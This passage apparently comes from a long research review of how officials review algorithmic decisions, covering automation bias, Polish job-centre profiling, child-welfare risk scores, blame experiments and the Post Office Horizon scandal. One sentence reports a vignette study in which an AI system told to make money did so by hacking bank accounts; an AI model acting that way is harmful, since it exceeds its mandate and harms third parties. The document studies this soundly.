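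Reviewers may also accept advice about some people more readily than about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits a stereotype. They asked participants in the Netherlands to judge teachers, and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In an experiment with 605 people, participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In a second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

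A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more alert to bias. The evidence is therefore mixed. But if staff accept wrong results about one group and correct wrong results about another, agencies that measure review by the overall override rate could miss the problem, because that rate can still look reasonable.

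Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is pessimistic about human review. He concludes that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. People defer to bad advice and reject good advice, so their overrides are usually mistaken. In the formula's terms, $h$ is too low and $f$ is too high.

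Green also doubts the usual remedies. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. An algorithm may therefore draw reviewers' attention away from the factors it leaves out, which some agencies expect reviewers to consider.

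Much of this evidence comes from experiments, where participants often know little that the algorithm does not. A caseworker who has just read a teacher's account of a child's injury may know much that the algorithm does not. Green acknowledges one study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, but also cites research in which a model's errors made experts' judgements worse. His conclusion that people cannot *reliably* oversee algorithms is well supported, but it does not mean that they never can. The studies of officials at work show large differences between settings.

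### Police officers and judges

Police have accepted wrong results that they could have rejected. During trials of live facial recognition in London, officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were, according to research that Green cites. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect.

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Green reports that judges in several jurisdictions frequently overrode the tools' recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in jail than the tools' designers had expected. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

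A study of bail in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, traced a growing racial gap to differences in how judges used a tool meant to make decisions consistent. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode its recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

Some of the judges' overrides cannot be shown to be wrong. If a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court. The judge may also have heard something that the score did not include. The racial gap among defendants with equal scores is harder to explain this way, although their cases may still differ.

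In Maryland, court staff miscalculated the recommended sentences in some cases, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how judges respond to recommendations known to be wrong. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more likely to follow a mistakenly lenient recommendation for a violent offence, and tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly severe. The judges evidently did not follow the recommendations blindly, but which mistakes they corrected depended on whether the error was lenient or severe.

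All of these studies are several years old, and they describe officials with high status and considerable independence, who work under different pressures from a clerk in a job centre.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to use software that sorted every unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. The labour ministry kept the method secret until a newspaper published leaked documents and a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won a court case. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) describes how the method worked.

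The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight came from registration records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, with more points meaning the person seemed harder to employ. Women received one point for being women. People with more than 22 points in total went into the second profile, and those with more than 59 went into the third.

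The profile determined what help people could get. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third could use hardly any of it, though they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 33% of unemployed people were in the third profile.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors could reject the computer's choice of profile, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Even if all those changes were right, review corrected less than 1% of results. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination.

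In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change, so misplaced trust seems a poor explanation for such a low rate. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG adds that the rules made it hard to move a person to another profile.

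*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. Its study of the Polish system finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself influence reviewers. The distinction between mental limitations and circumstances matters for remedies as well as blame, because more training about automation bias would not have helped a counsellor who saw that a profile was wrong but expected a reprimand for changing it.

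Staff could also influence the result in a way that would not have appeared in the override statistics. A counsellor had to match what the person said to one of the preset answers. Someone who had no hope of finding work and thought the job centre should find it for them received 7 points, while someone who thought they had a chance but needed the job centre's support received none. If a person's total of 62 included those 7 points, choosing the more hopeful answer instead would lower it to 55 and move them from the third profile to the second.

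AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied widely between offices. In many places the computer effectively made the decision, in others its result was one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes counsellors might adapt the result to what the unemployed person wanted. If a counsellor adapted it through the questionnaire, the statistics would show only that she had accepted the computer's profile.

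### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The main evidence that frontline staff can resist a wrong score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its child-abuse hotline staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to predict whether authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Staff see a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the family. They then decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate.

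The software labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's score for removal from home was 18 or more, but a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

For some time after the launch, a technical fault caused database searches to return zeros instead of the correct values, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done, using data on 11,802 reports. The fault provided unusually valuable evidence because an ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that deliberately gave child-protection workers false scores.

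Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. Later investigations generally supported these choices. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other families they visited.

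The staff were much better at noticing danger that the score had missed than at noticing when it overstated the danger. Outside the highest range, they showed little sign of recognising scores that were too high. A worker may reasonably fear missing a case of abuse more than starting an unnecessary investigation, but that caution harms families who are investigated needlessly.

The staff could do this without realising that the software was broken, because they could still hear the caller's account and look at the original records in a separate system, where the missing information was correct. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well.

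Under the formula from the start of this section, however, the overrides probably spoiled more results than they fixed, assuming the correct label was always the right decision. Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones, so most overrides could have been right only if about 40% or more of the labels were mistaken. The true share was probably lower, because the displayed scores were usually equal or very close to the correct ones.

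But following the correct label was not always the right decision. The label came from old records and did not reflect what the caller had just said, and the county did not expect staff to follow it every time. Some of the families that staff chose not to investigate despite a correct label probably needed no investigation. The study gives good evidence that staff could, to some extent, tell wrong scores from right ones. It cannot show how many mistakes they prevented overall, because nobody knows the right decision in every case.

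### How caseworkers talk about a score

Records of decisions show whether staff followed a score, but not why. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, said. The county had just introduced its own tool, which also produced scores from 1 to 20. A child who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of being removed from home within two years, and even a child with the top score had only a 35% chance.

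Caseworkers met in teams to review reports of abuse and neglect. They read the family's history and then the new report before discussing what to do. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and told those teams to look at it only after their first discussion. It recorded the meetings on video, and the researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

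The score rarely changed anyone's mind. When it matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted this, and the researchers never saw them question a score that supported their decision. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another considered such scores useless. The team therefore got no help from the score in many of the ambiguous cases, where help would have been most valuable. The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which could have made a 12 more meaningful, but nobody discussed it.

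When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they looked for faults in it. Some of their reasons were good. The tool used only information about the past, so it could not account for an injury in the new report or a parent who had recently stopped taking medication. But caseworkers also guessed at how the tool worked, and assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

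The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to close a report but decided to act after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other). The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions.

This is almost the reverse of automation bias. The teams formed a view before consulting the score, so they did not simply copy it, but they then used it mainly to confirm that view. Such a team can reject a wrong score that contradicts its view, but it has little chance of catching a mistake it shares with the software, because it stops discussing the case once the score agrees.

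The evidence comes from one county, where the tool was new and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The researchers did not assess whether the teams' decisions were right, so the findings do not show that the teams decided badly. The findings do suggest that an override can come from real knowledge about a family or from a mistaken theory about the software, and an agency that only counts overrides will not know which.

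### Trials in which decisions improved

Recent experiments have found better results when staff receive a score but keep the final decision. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received the usual case records for every referral and a risk score for some of them. When they had the score, they arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, while little changed for the others. There were fewer reports of maltreatment afterwards. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

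An earlier trial, *Better Together?* (2025), involved 4,681 reports of possible child maltreatment. Teams that decided which families to investigate could see a score for some families, chosen at random, in addition to their usual information. Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These disparities were about half as large when teams had the score. Access to the score also reduced the excess investigation of low-risk Black children.

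A person deciding alone is often a low standard for a new system to beat. *Better Together?* reports that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment in California from 2014 to 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Both trials are strong evidence that a score can help people make decisions, but weaker evidence that people catch a score's mistakes, because they compared staff who had a score with staff who had none. If the supervisors in Northampton had followed the score more often, the children might have done better still, or worse. An agency could not let these scores decide alone, because they are built from old records and do not include the new allegation. Somebody has to consider both.

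The Douglas County transcripts came from a larger randomised trial, which found that the score had a modest effect. According to Eiermann and colleagues, staff who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but treated low-risk cases much as before. Differences between workers may also dilute the effect. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than others to order an investigation, even for reports with the same score and similar characteristics. Some of these workers must have been making the wrong choice, but the difference alone cannot show whether experience had made the senior staff wiser or more cautious.

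The trials are evidence against the strongest version of Green's pessimism, because they show that people with discretion do not always waste or misuse a computer's advice. But the officials in these trials had case records, colleagues or supervisors to consult, and authority over the result. Their success is little evidence of what a Polish counsellor could have achieved in a few minutes under a supervisor who disliked changes.

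### What a low override rate can hide

How often staff override a system depends both on how many mistakes it makes and on how well reviewers recognise them. A low override rate therefore does not prove that staff approve everything without looking, as officials and journalists often assume, or that the system is accurate, as vendors can claim.

The table shows three invented systems that each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In each system, reviewers override ten results, or 1%.

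| | Wrong before review | Wrong results overridden | Right results overridden | Wrong after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, timid reviewers | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Fair system, careless reviewers | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

The reviewers in the first row did their job perfectly. Those in the second were right every time they intervened but left 95% of the errors in place, as staff might if they feared a reprimand. Those in the third overrode 1% of all decisions, whether or not the decisions were right, and made the results slightly worse. The three groups cannot be told apart by their override rate. A higher rate is not necessarily better either, because a manager who demanded more overrides from the first group would get new mistakes.

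A few overrides can also have large effects on particular people. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) simulated an official who could change only a limited number of an algorithm's recommendations. They found that the official could still significantly affect the overall outcome. If the ten people in the table all belonged to a minority group of 50 people, the reviewers would have changed the result for one in five of that group.

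Staff may also avoid needing an override by changing what they enter, as Polish counsellors could. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports on a study of child-welfare workers, some of whom manipulated a risk assessment in a state with strict rules about the score. To detect this, an auditor would have to look for answers that staff changed just before submitting a form, or for scores that cluster just below a threshold.

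Activity logs can expose the worst failures to review, such as Cigna's batches of denials. Time spent is weaker evidence that a review did happen, because a reviewer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be answering email.

A stronger test is to vary what reviewers see, as the Swiss trial did by giving placement officers a mixture of GeoMatch's recommendations and random ones. Accidents can also create this variation, as the fault in Allegheny County did. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used another accident, in a large American county whose computer system could display a risk score during morning screening sessions but not in the afternoon. They compared decisions made with and without the score, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. This comparison shows how much the score influences staff, but researchers still need some measure of the right decision to know whether that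 influence improves decisions.

The most direct evidence would come from having independent experts re-examine a random sample of all cases, a check that insurance denials also need. If the experts did not see what the system or the original reviewer had chosen, their answers could be used to estimate $e$, $h$ and $f$, though the experts' own accuracy would limit these estimates. For forecasts, the agency would also have to track what happened to people, and it would still never learn what would have happened under the other decision.

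If staff missed most errors, the agency could test whether they should have caught them by giving the same cases to a second group of experienced staff, with the same screen, records and few minutes for review. If the second group caught the errors, the original reviewers would need to explain why they had not. If the second group also missed them, the fault would lie mainly with whoever decided what reviewers could see and how much time they had.

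## Whom people blame when a person and an algorithm fail together

The public or a jury may not excuse reviewers who had no real chance of catching an error. Researchers have mostly studied how people assign blame by giving participants vignettes, which are short invented stories, varying a detail, and asking how much they blame each person or system. If Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes a general habit, we would expect participants to blame the nearest human even when that person controlled very little.

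### How responsible overseers feel

Overseers seem to judge themselves by whether they had a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a delivery drone through ten emergencies on video. In each emergency, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

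Participants then rated their own responsibility for the crash. Those with only one option felt much less responsible than everyone else, but people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Based on the test statistic, the number of options explained roughly a third of the variation in these ratings, a large effect.

Participants given one option could still reject it, but across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice.

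The findings about the AI are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer did not change.

These participants were judging themselves. An employee with no real choice may feel innocent and still face blame from everyone else.

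### Whether a person in the loop shields the organisation

In a vignette experiment set in a hospital, observers' judgements depended on whether a nurse had any control over an AI system, but hardly at all on what kind of control. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports the experiment in far less detail than a full paper would. In its vignettes, the AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority and the patient dies. Depending on the vignette, the nurse has to authorise the system's decisions (in the loop), can intervene when necessary (on the loop), or has no control once the system is running (out of the loop).

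The 260 participants in the first experiment held a nurse in the loop and a nurse on the loop about equally responsible, although regulators and scholars emphasize the distinction. Both ratings differed greatly from those for a nurse out of the loop, with Cohen's *d* above 1.39. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Ratings of the hospital's board and of the IT staff who designed the system also differed, with a *d* above 0.73, but the abstract does not include the direction.

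A second experiment, with 520 participants, varied the quality of the system's design. In the good version, the system responded to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the design failed these requirements, ratings of the nurse's responsibility did not detectably change, but participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The abstract calls these effects pronounced, but by its own figures the design explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

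If benefits offices work the same way, an inquiry that exposes badly designed software could damage the managers' reputation without improving the caseworker's.

Experiments about cars show more directly how a human supervisor affects blame for a company. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of a paper published in 2020, describes a car that kills a pedestrian because nobody swerves. In one study, 779 Americans used a 100-point scale to rate the blame and causal responsibility of the human and of either the car or its manufacturer. The table gives the averages of the two ratings combined.

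| Who was driving | Human | Car or manufacturer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human alone | 76 | 36 |
| Car alone, human as passenger | 33 | 76 |
| Car, with a human who should have intervened | 70 | 60 |
| Human, with a car that should have intervened | 73 | 49 |

Turning the passenger into a supervisor raised the human's blame rating by 38 points and lowered the industry's by 16, so having a human in the loop did shift some blame away from the company. But the supervisor was blamed no more than a person driving an ordinary car. In another study, with 786 participants, a human who failed to correct the main driver was rated 73 if that driver was a machine and 74 if it was another human. Participants gave the machine's mistake less weight but did not blame the human more.

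Participants did not always favour the machine, either. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, they blamed the second driver heavily, rating the blame at 87 for a human and 84 for a machine. In a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, whether the driver was human or machine made no significant difference.

The supervisor in these stories was responsible for intervening and had the power to do it, so blaming her was not unfair. Blaming the machine less is harder to defend, because it had also made a fatal mistake and participants rated humans and machines as equally competent.

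Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reports that Franklin and colleagues found automated drivers received more blame than human drivers in every situation they tested. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45, a standardised difference of 0.66. They also thought the user was much less able than the AI to foresee what would happen.

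Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the human in each story could have done. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* draws on a psychological model by Malle and colleagues, in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had the duty and the capacity to prevent it. The car's supervisor had both, while the user who asked for money had little reason to expect a burglary. The model does not explain why participants discounted the machine's mistake when a human had also failed.

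Better explanations from the software may not change whom people blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that whether an AI system was explainable had no effect on how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users.

### Whether following the system is an excuse

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found that officials may not be able to avoid blame by pointing to an algorithm. Critics of algorithms in government often worry that officials will do this. The researchers told 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both gave advice.

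Participants blamed the judge slightly more for following an algorithm's recommendation than for making the same decision alone, a difference of about 9% of the blame scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge. Following a human adviser protected the judge no better. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,423 new participants, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that following the algorithm did not reduce the blame on the judge. Some participants apparently thought that a judge who relied on it had neglected the duty to use their own judgement.

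The evidence is mixed. In experiments about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and health care, participants held a human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed. The reduction was similar when a human adviser had contributed. It may be less clear after a biased decision than after a fatal release whether the person or the adviser caused the problem.

People may also separate responsibility from punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to act generously, the average score was 37.5 for a human adviser and 35.0 for an AI. Participants assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker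 in both cases, and they did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI.

People can also blame an AI system for something it did not do. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, paired 113 students with a partner on a messaging app and asked each pair to agree on who should get places in a lifeboat. The partner worked for the researchers and, in half the conversations, refused to agree. On an ordinary app, students assigned the partner 83.5% of the responsibility for the failure. On an app that suggested replies written by AI, they assigned the partner 64.0%, and some gave part of the blame to the AI, although the partner had not used any of the suggested replies.

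The title reverses Elish's term, because here the software protected a person from blame. But each of these two groups had only 24 students, and the shares they assigned had to add up to 100%. Only students using the AI app could assign a share to the AI, so merely having a third party to blame may have lowered the partner's share. A failed chat between students is also very different from an official decision.

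### Whether overriding it and being wrong costs more

Mock-jury studies of doctors provide the best evidence that a mistaken override can be judged more harshly than a mistaken acceptance. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks for inclusion. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score meant a lower risk of liability.

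In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans. They also recruited 1,358 German adults and, into 2024, 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts in malpractice cases. The table rearranges some of the results by the dose the patient received.

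| Participants and dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had advised against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| US adults 2020, standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| US adults 2020, non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults 2023, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults 2023, non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors, non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Tobia and colleagues emphasise the difference between accepting and rejecting advice to give the standard dose (Cohen's *d* = 1.14). But a doctor who rejected that advice also gave a non-standard dose, so the comparison combines two possible reasons for blame. For either dose, rejecting the AI's advice lowered a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020. Giving the non-standard dose lowered it by another 0.68 points.

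By 2023 the American penalty for going against the AI had fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size, again whichever dose the doctor gave. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that they replicated the earlier pattern. The German public also penalized doctors who went against the AI to give the standard dose, by 0.30 points. When the doctor gave the non-standard dose, Germans rated those who followed the AI and those who went against it almost the same.

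A doctor who receives unorthodox advice from software therefore has no obviously safe choice, because the doctor must depart from either normal practice or the software's advice. American participants in 2023 gave accepting and rejecting the advice statistically equivalent ratings.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits over diagnoses that radiologists had missed. In one case, a radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

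Information about the AI's errors changed these verdicts. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Participants also penalized radiologists less for disagreeing with the AI when they learned that half of its alarms were false. In that case, support for the patient dropped from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to AZmed, a vendor of radiology software.

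Blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had wrongly rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. About 75% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The study was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State.

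The experiment on judges did not find such a penalty. Participants blamed a judge who released the driver against an algorithm's advice no more than one who followed the algorithm, but more than one who decided alone, by about 6% of the scale. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge who went against the algorithm about 33% more than those with the least trust did. Trust in experts may explain some of the conflict between the studies if people regard medical software as more expert than software that predicts crime, but none of the experiments compared the two directly.

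### When deferring is the safer choice

The radiology results can illustrate the choice facing an employee who doubts a system's output. The payoff table shows the approximate percentage of mock jurors who would side against the employee, assuming nobody complains when no harm occurs.

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employee defers | 0 | 50 |
| Employee overrides | 73 | 0 |

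Let $p$ be the chance, in the employee's view, that the system is wrong. Deferring carries an expected risk of $50p$, and overriding carries one of $73(1-p)$. Deferring is therefore safer for the employee when

$$50p < 73(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{73}{123} \approx 0.59.$$

If an employee thinks the system is 55% likely to be wrong, and the two possible mistakes would do equal harm, overriding it is better for the person affected. But the employee's own risk is about 33 for overriding and 27.5 for deferring, so an employee who wants to protect themselves would accept a result that is probably wrong.

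If mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances drew equal blame, as they did in the experiment on judges, the threshold would be 50% and this conflict would disappear. It would also disappear for radiologists if jurors knew that half of the AI's alarms were false.

An office can raise the threshold without anyone blaming overrides more harshly. If every override requires paperwork and a conversation with a supervisor, even a correct one means extra work. Adding 10 points to both cells in the lower row would raise the threshold from 59% to about 67%.

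Unequal checking could matter more. Suppose managers examine every override, but wrongly accepted refusals come to light only when patients appeal. Patients appealed 18% of refusals in the inspector general's study of nursing-facility requests. If the same proportion of wrong refusals came to light, and the blame for each discovered mistake were equal, deferring would be safer until the employee was about 85% sure that the system was wrong:

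$$\frac{1}{1+0.18} \approx 0.85.$$

These thresholds describe incentives, and many employees will accept some personal risk to help a client. But the calculation shows how staff without automation bias could still rationally approve results they distrust.

### From cars and hospitals to a benefits office

Awad and colleagues expected similar patterns among judges, doctors and other people who work with machines, though they warned that each field would have its own complications. In a benefits or claims office, one complication is that nobody tells the public who made the mistake. Vignettes describe what the person and the system each did, but a claimant with a refusal letter may not know that software produced it, and may assume that the caseworker had powers she lacked.

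Participants did respond to a person's power when the story made it clear. They blamed a passenger much less than a supervisor, and a nurse's rating depended heavily on whether she was out of the loop. If the Universal Credit claimant understood that agency staff cannot change an employer's figures, she might well excuse the caseworker. The experiments are compatible with the explanation that people blame employees unfairly because they overestimate what the employees could have done. They lend little support to the idea that people knowingly blame a powerless employee.

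Staff with some nominal power have more reason to worry. In the hospital experiment, the nurse on the loop received about as much blame as the nurse who authorised each decision. A Polish job-centre counsellor could expect similar blame from anyone who knew only that she was allowed to change the result. None of these experiments varied how much time the reviewer had or what the reviewer risked by refusing, so they cannot show whether observers would make allowances for either.

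The stakes and the professions also differ. Most of the stories involve death or serious injury rather than a wrong benefit award. Participants may also expect more independent judgement from a judge or a doctor than from a clerk, so they could be readier to excuse a clerk who defers. If so, the payoff table would understate the clerk's incentive to defer.

Nearly all the participants were members of the public who answered a survey privately, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. Employees also have more to fear from a line manager than from a jury, and none of these studies asked managers how they would treat a subordinate who had wrongly followed or overridden a system. An experiment could show managers, claimants and members of the public the same wrong refusal, and vary whether the caseworker could change it, had time to check it and would have faced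 a reprimand for doing so. If managers punished staff more for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it, staff would have a reason to defer to it even if the public judged both mistakes alike.

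## How organisations assign responsibility after a system fails

Official inquiries can make managers give evidence and hand over documents, so they show how real organisations treated people after a failure, which survey experiments cannot. Inquiries examined the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In each case, the organisation first accused people, not always its own staff, who had no control over the error, and years passed before anyone senior had to answer for it.

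### How Horizon's shortfalls became thefts

Postmasters run British post office branches as small businesses under contract. Between September 1999 and early 2002, the Post Office installed Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu, in all of them. Postmasters entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. It gave them no recommendations to accept or reject, so they were not reviewing its decisions.

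Suppose a postmaster counts £8,000, but Horizon shows she should have £10,000. She may have miscounted, an assistant may have taken the money, or a bug may have shown a loss that never happened. She cannot tell which from the screen. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) confirmed that bugs sometimes produced false losses and gains, and that some Fujitsu employees had discovered this before the rollout.

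The Post Office's standard contract set out who paid for losses, and according to the law firm Haynes Boone, the Post Office allowed no negotiation over its terms. In contracts made before 2011, postmasters were responsible for all losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses caused by their assistants. On a plain reading, a postmaster owed nothing for a loss that existed only in the software, because nobody had caused it. But the Post Office insisted that the losses were real and demanded the money. It suspended thousands of postmasters over shortfalls, and those who got their branches back had usually accepted liability.

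A postmaster who could not pay was in more danger. To open the next morning, she might sign accounts showing that the cash matched. This was a false statement, so the Post Office could charge her with false accounting as well as theft. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, thought most defence lawyers would have advised that a conviction for theft probably meant immediate prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. A postmaster who had taken nothing therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty to false accounting.

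In England and Wales the Post Office brought these prosecutions itself until 2013, so the organisation that depended on Horizon also decided whether to charge people based on its data. This conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation, because public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland and relied on the same data. Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, and possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted.

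The Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", according to the Court of Appeal's *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited*. It treated a shortfall on the unreliable Horizon system as a definite loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. They could not, because the Post Office had not disclosed the material that cast doubt on Horizon. The judges added that each successful prosecution seemed to confirm that the system was reliable. Guilty pleas would have had the same effect, even when defendants entered them only to avoid prison.

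Some postmasters in turn started disciplinary proceedings against their own assistants, and some may have suspected relatives who helped behind the counter. They had a reason to look for a culprit in the branch, because their contract made them pay for whatever their assistants lost.

### Who knew about Horizon, and who has answered for it

Postmasters complained about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce such errors. Many of those who gave evidence were very reluctant to accept this. Managers could have stopped demanding repayment and bringing charges while they investigated. Instead, for practical purposes, the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate for as long as that version was in use.

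Individual postmasters could do little about this because each dispute looked like a question about one person's honesty or competence. In 2009 they formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and about 555 of them eventually sued together. Their case centred on whether the software was reliable and the contract was fair. The High Court's first main ruling, *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), dealt with the contracts. According to the Post Office's *Common Issues Judgment Summary*, it changed the clause on losses so that postmasters had to pay for an assistant's losses only if the assistant had been negligent, careless or mistaken. A second ruling that year accepted the claimants' main arguments about the Horizon software.

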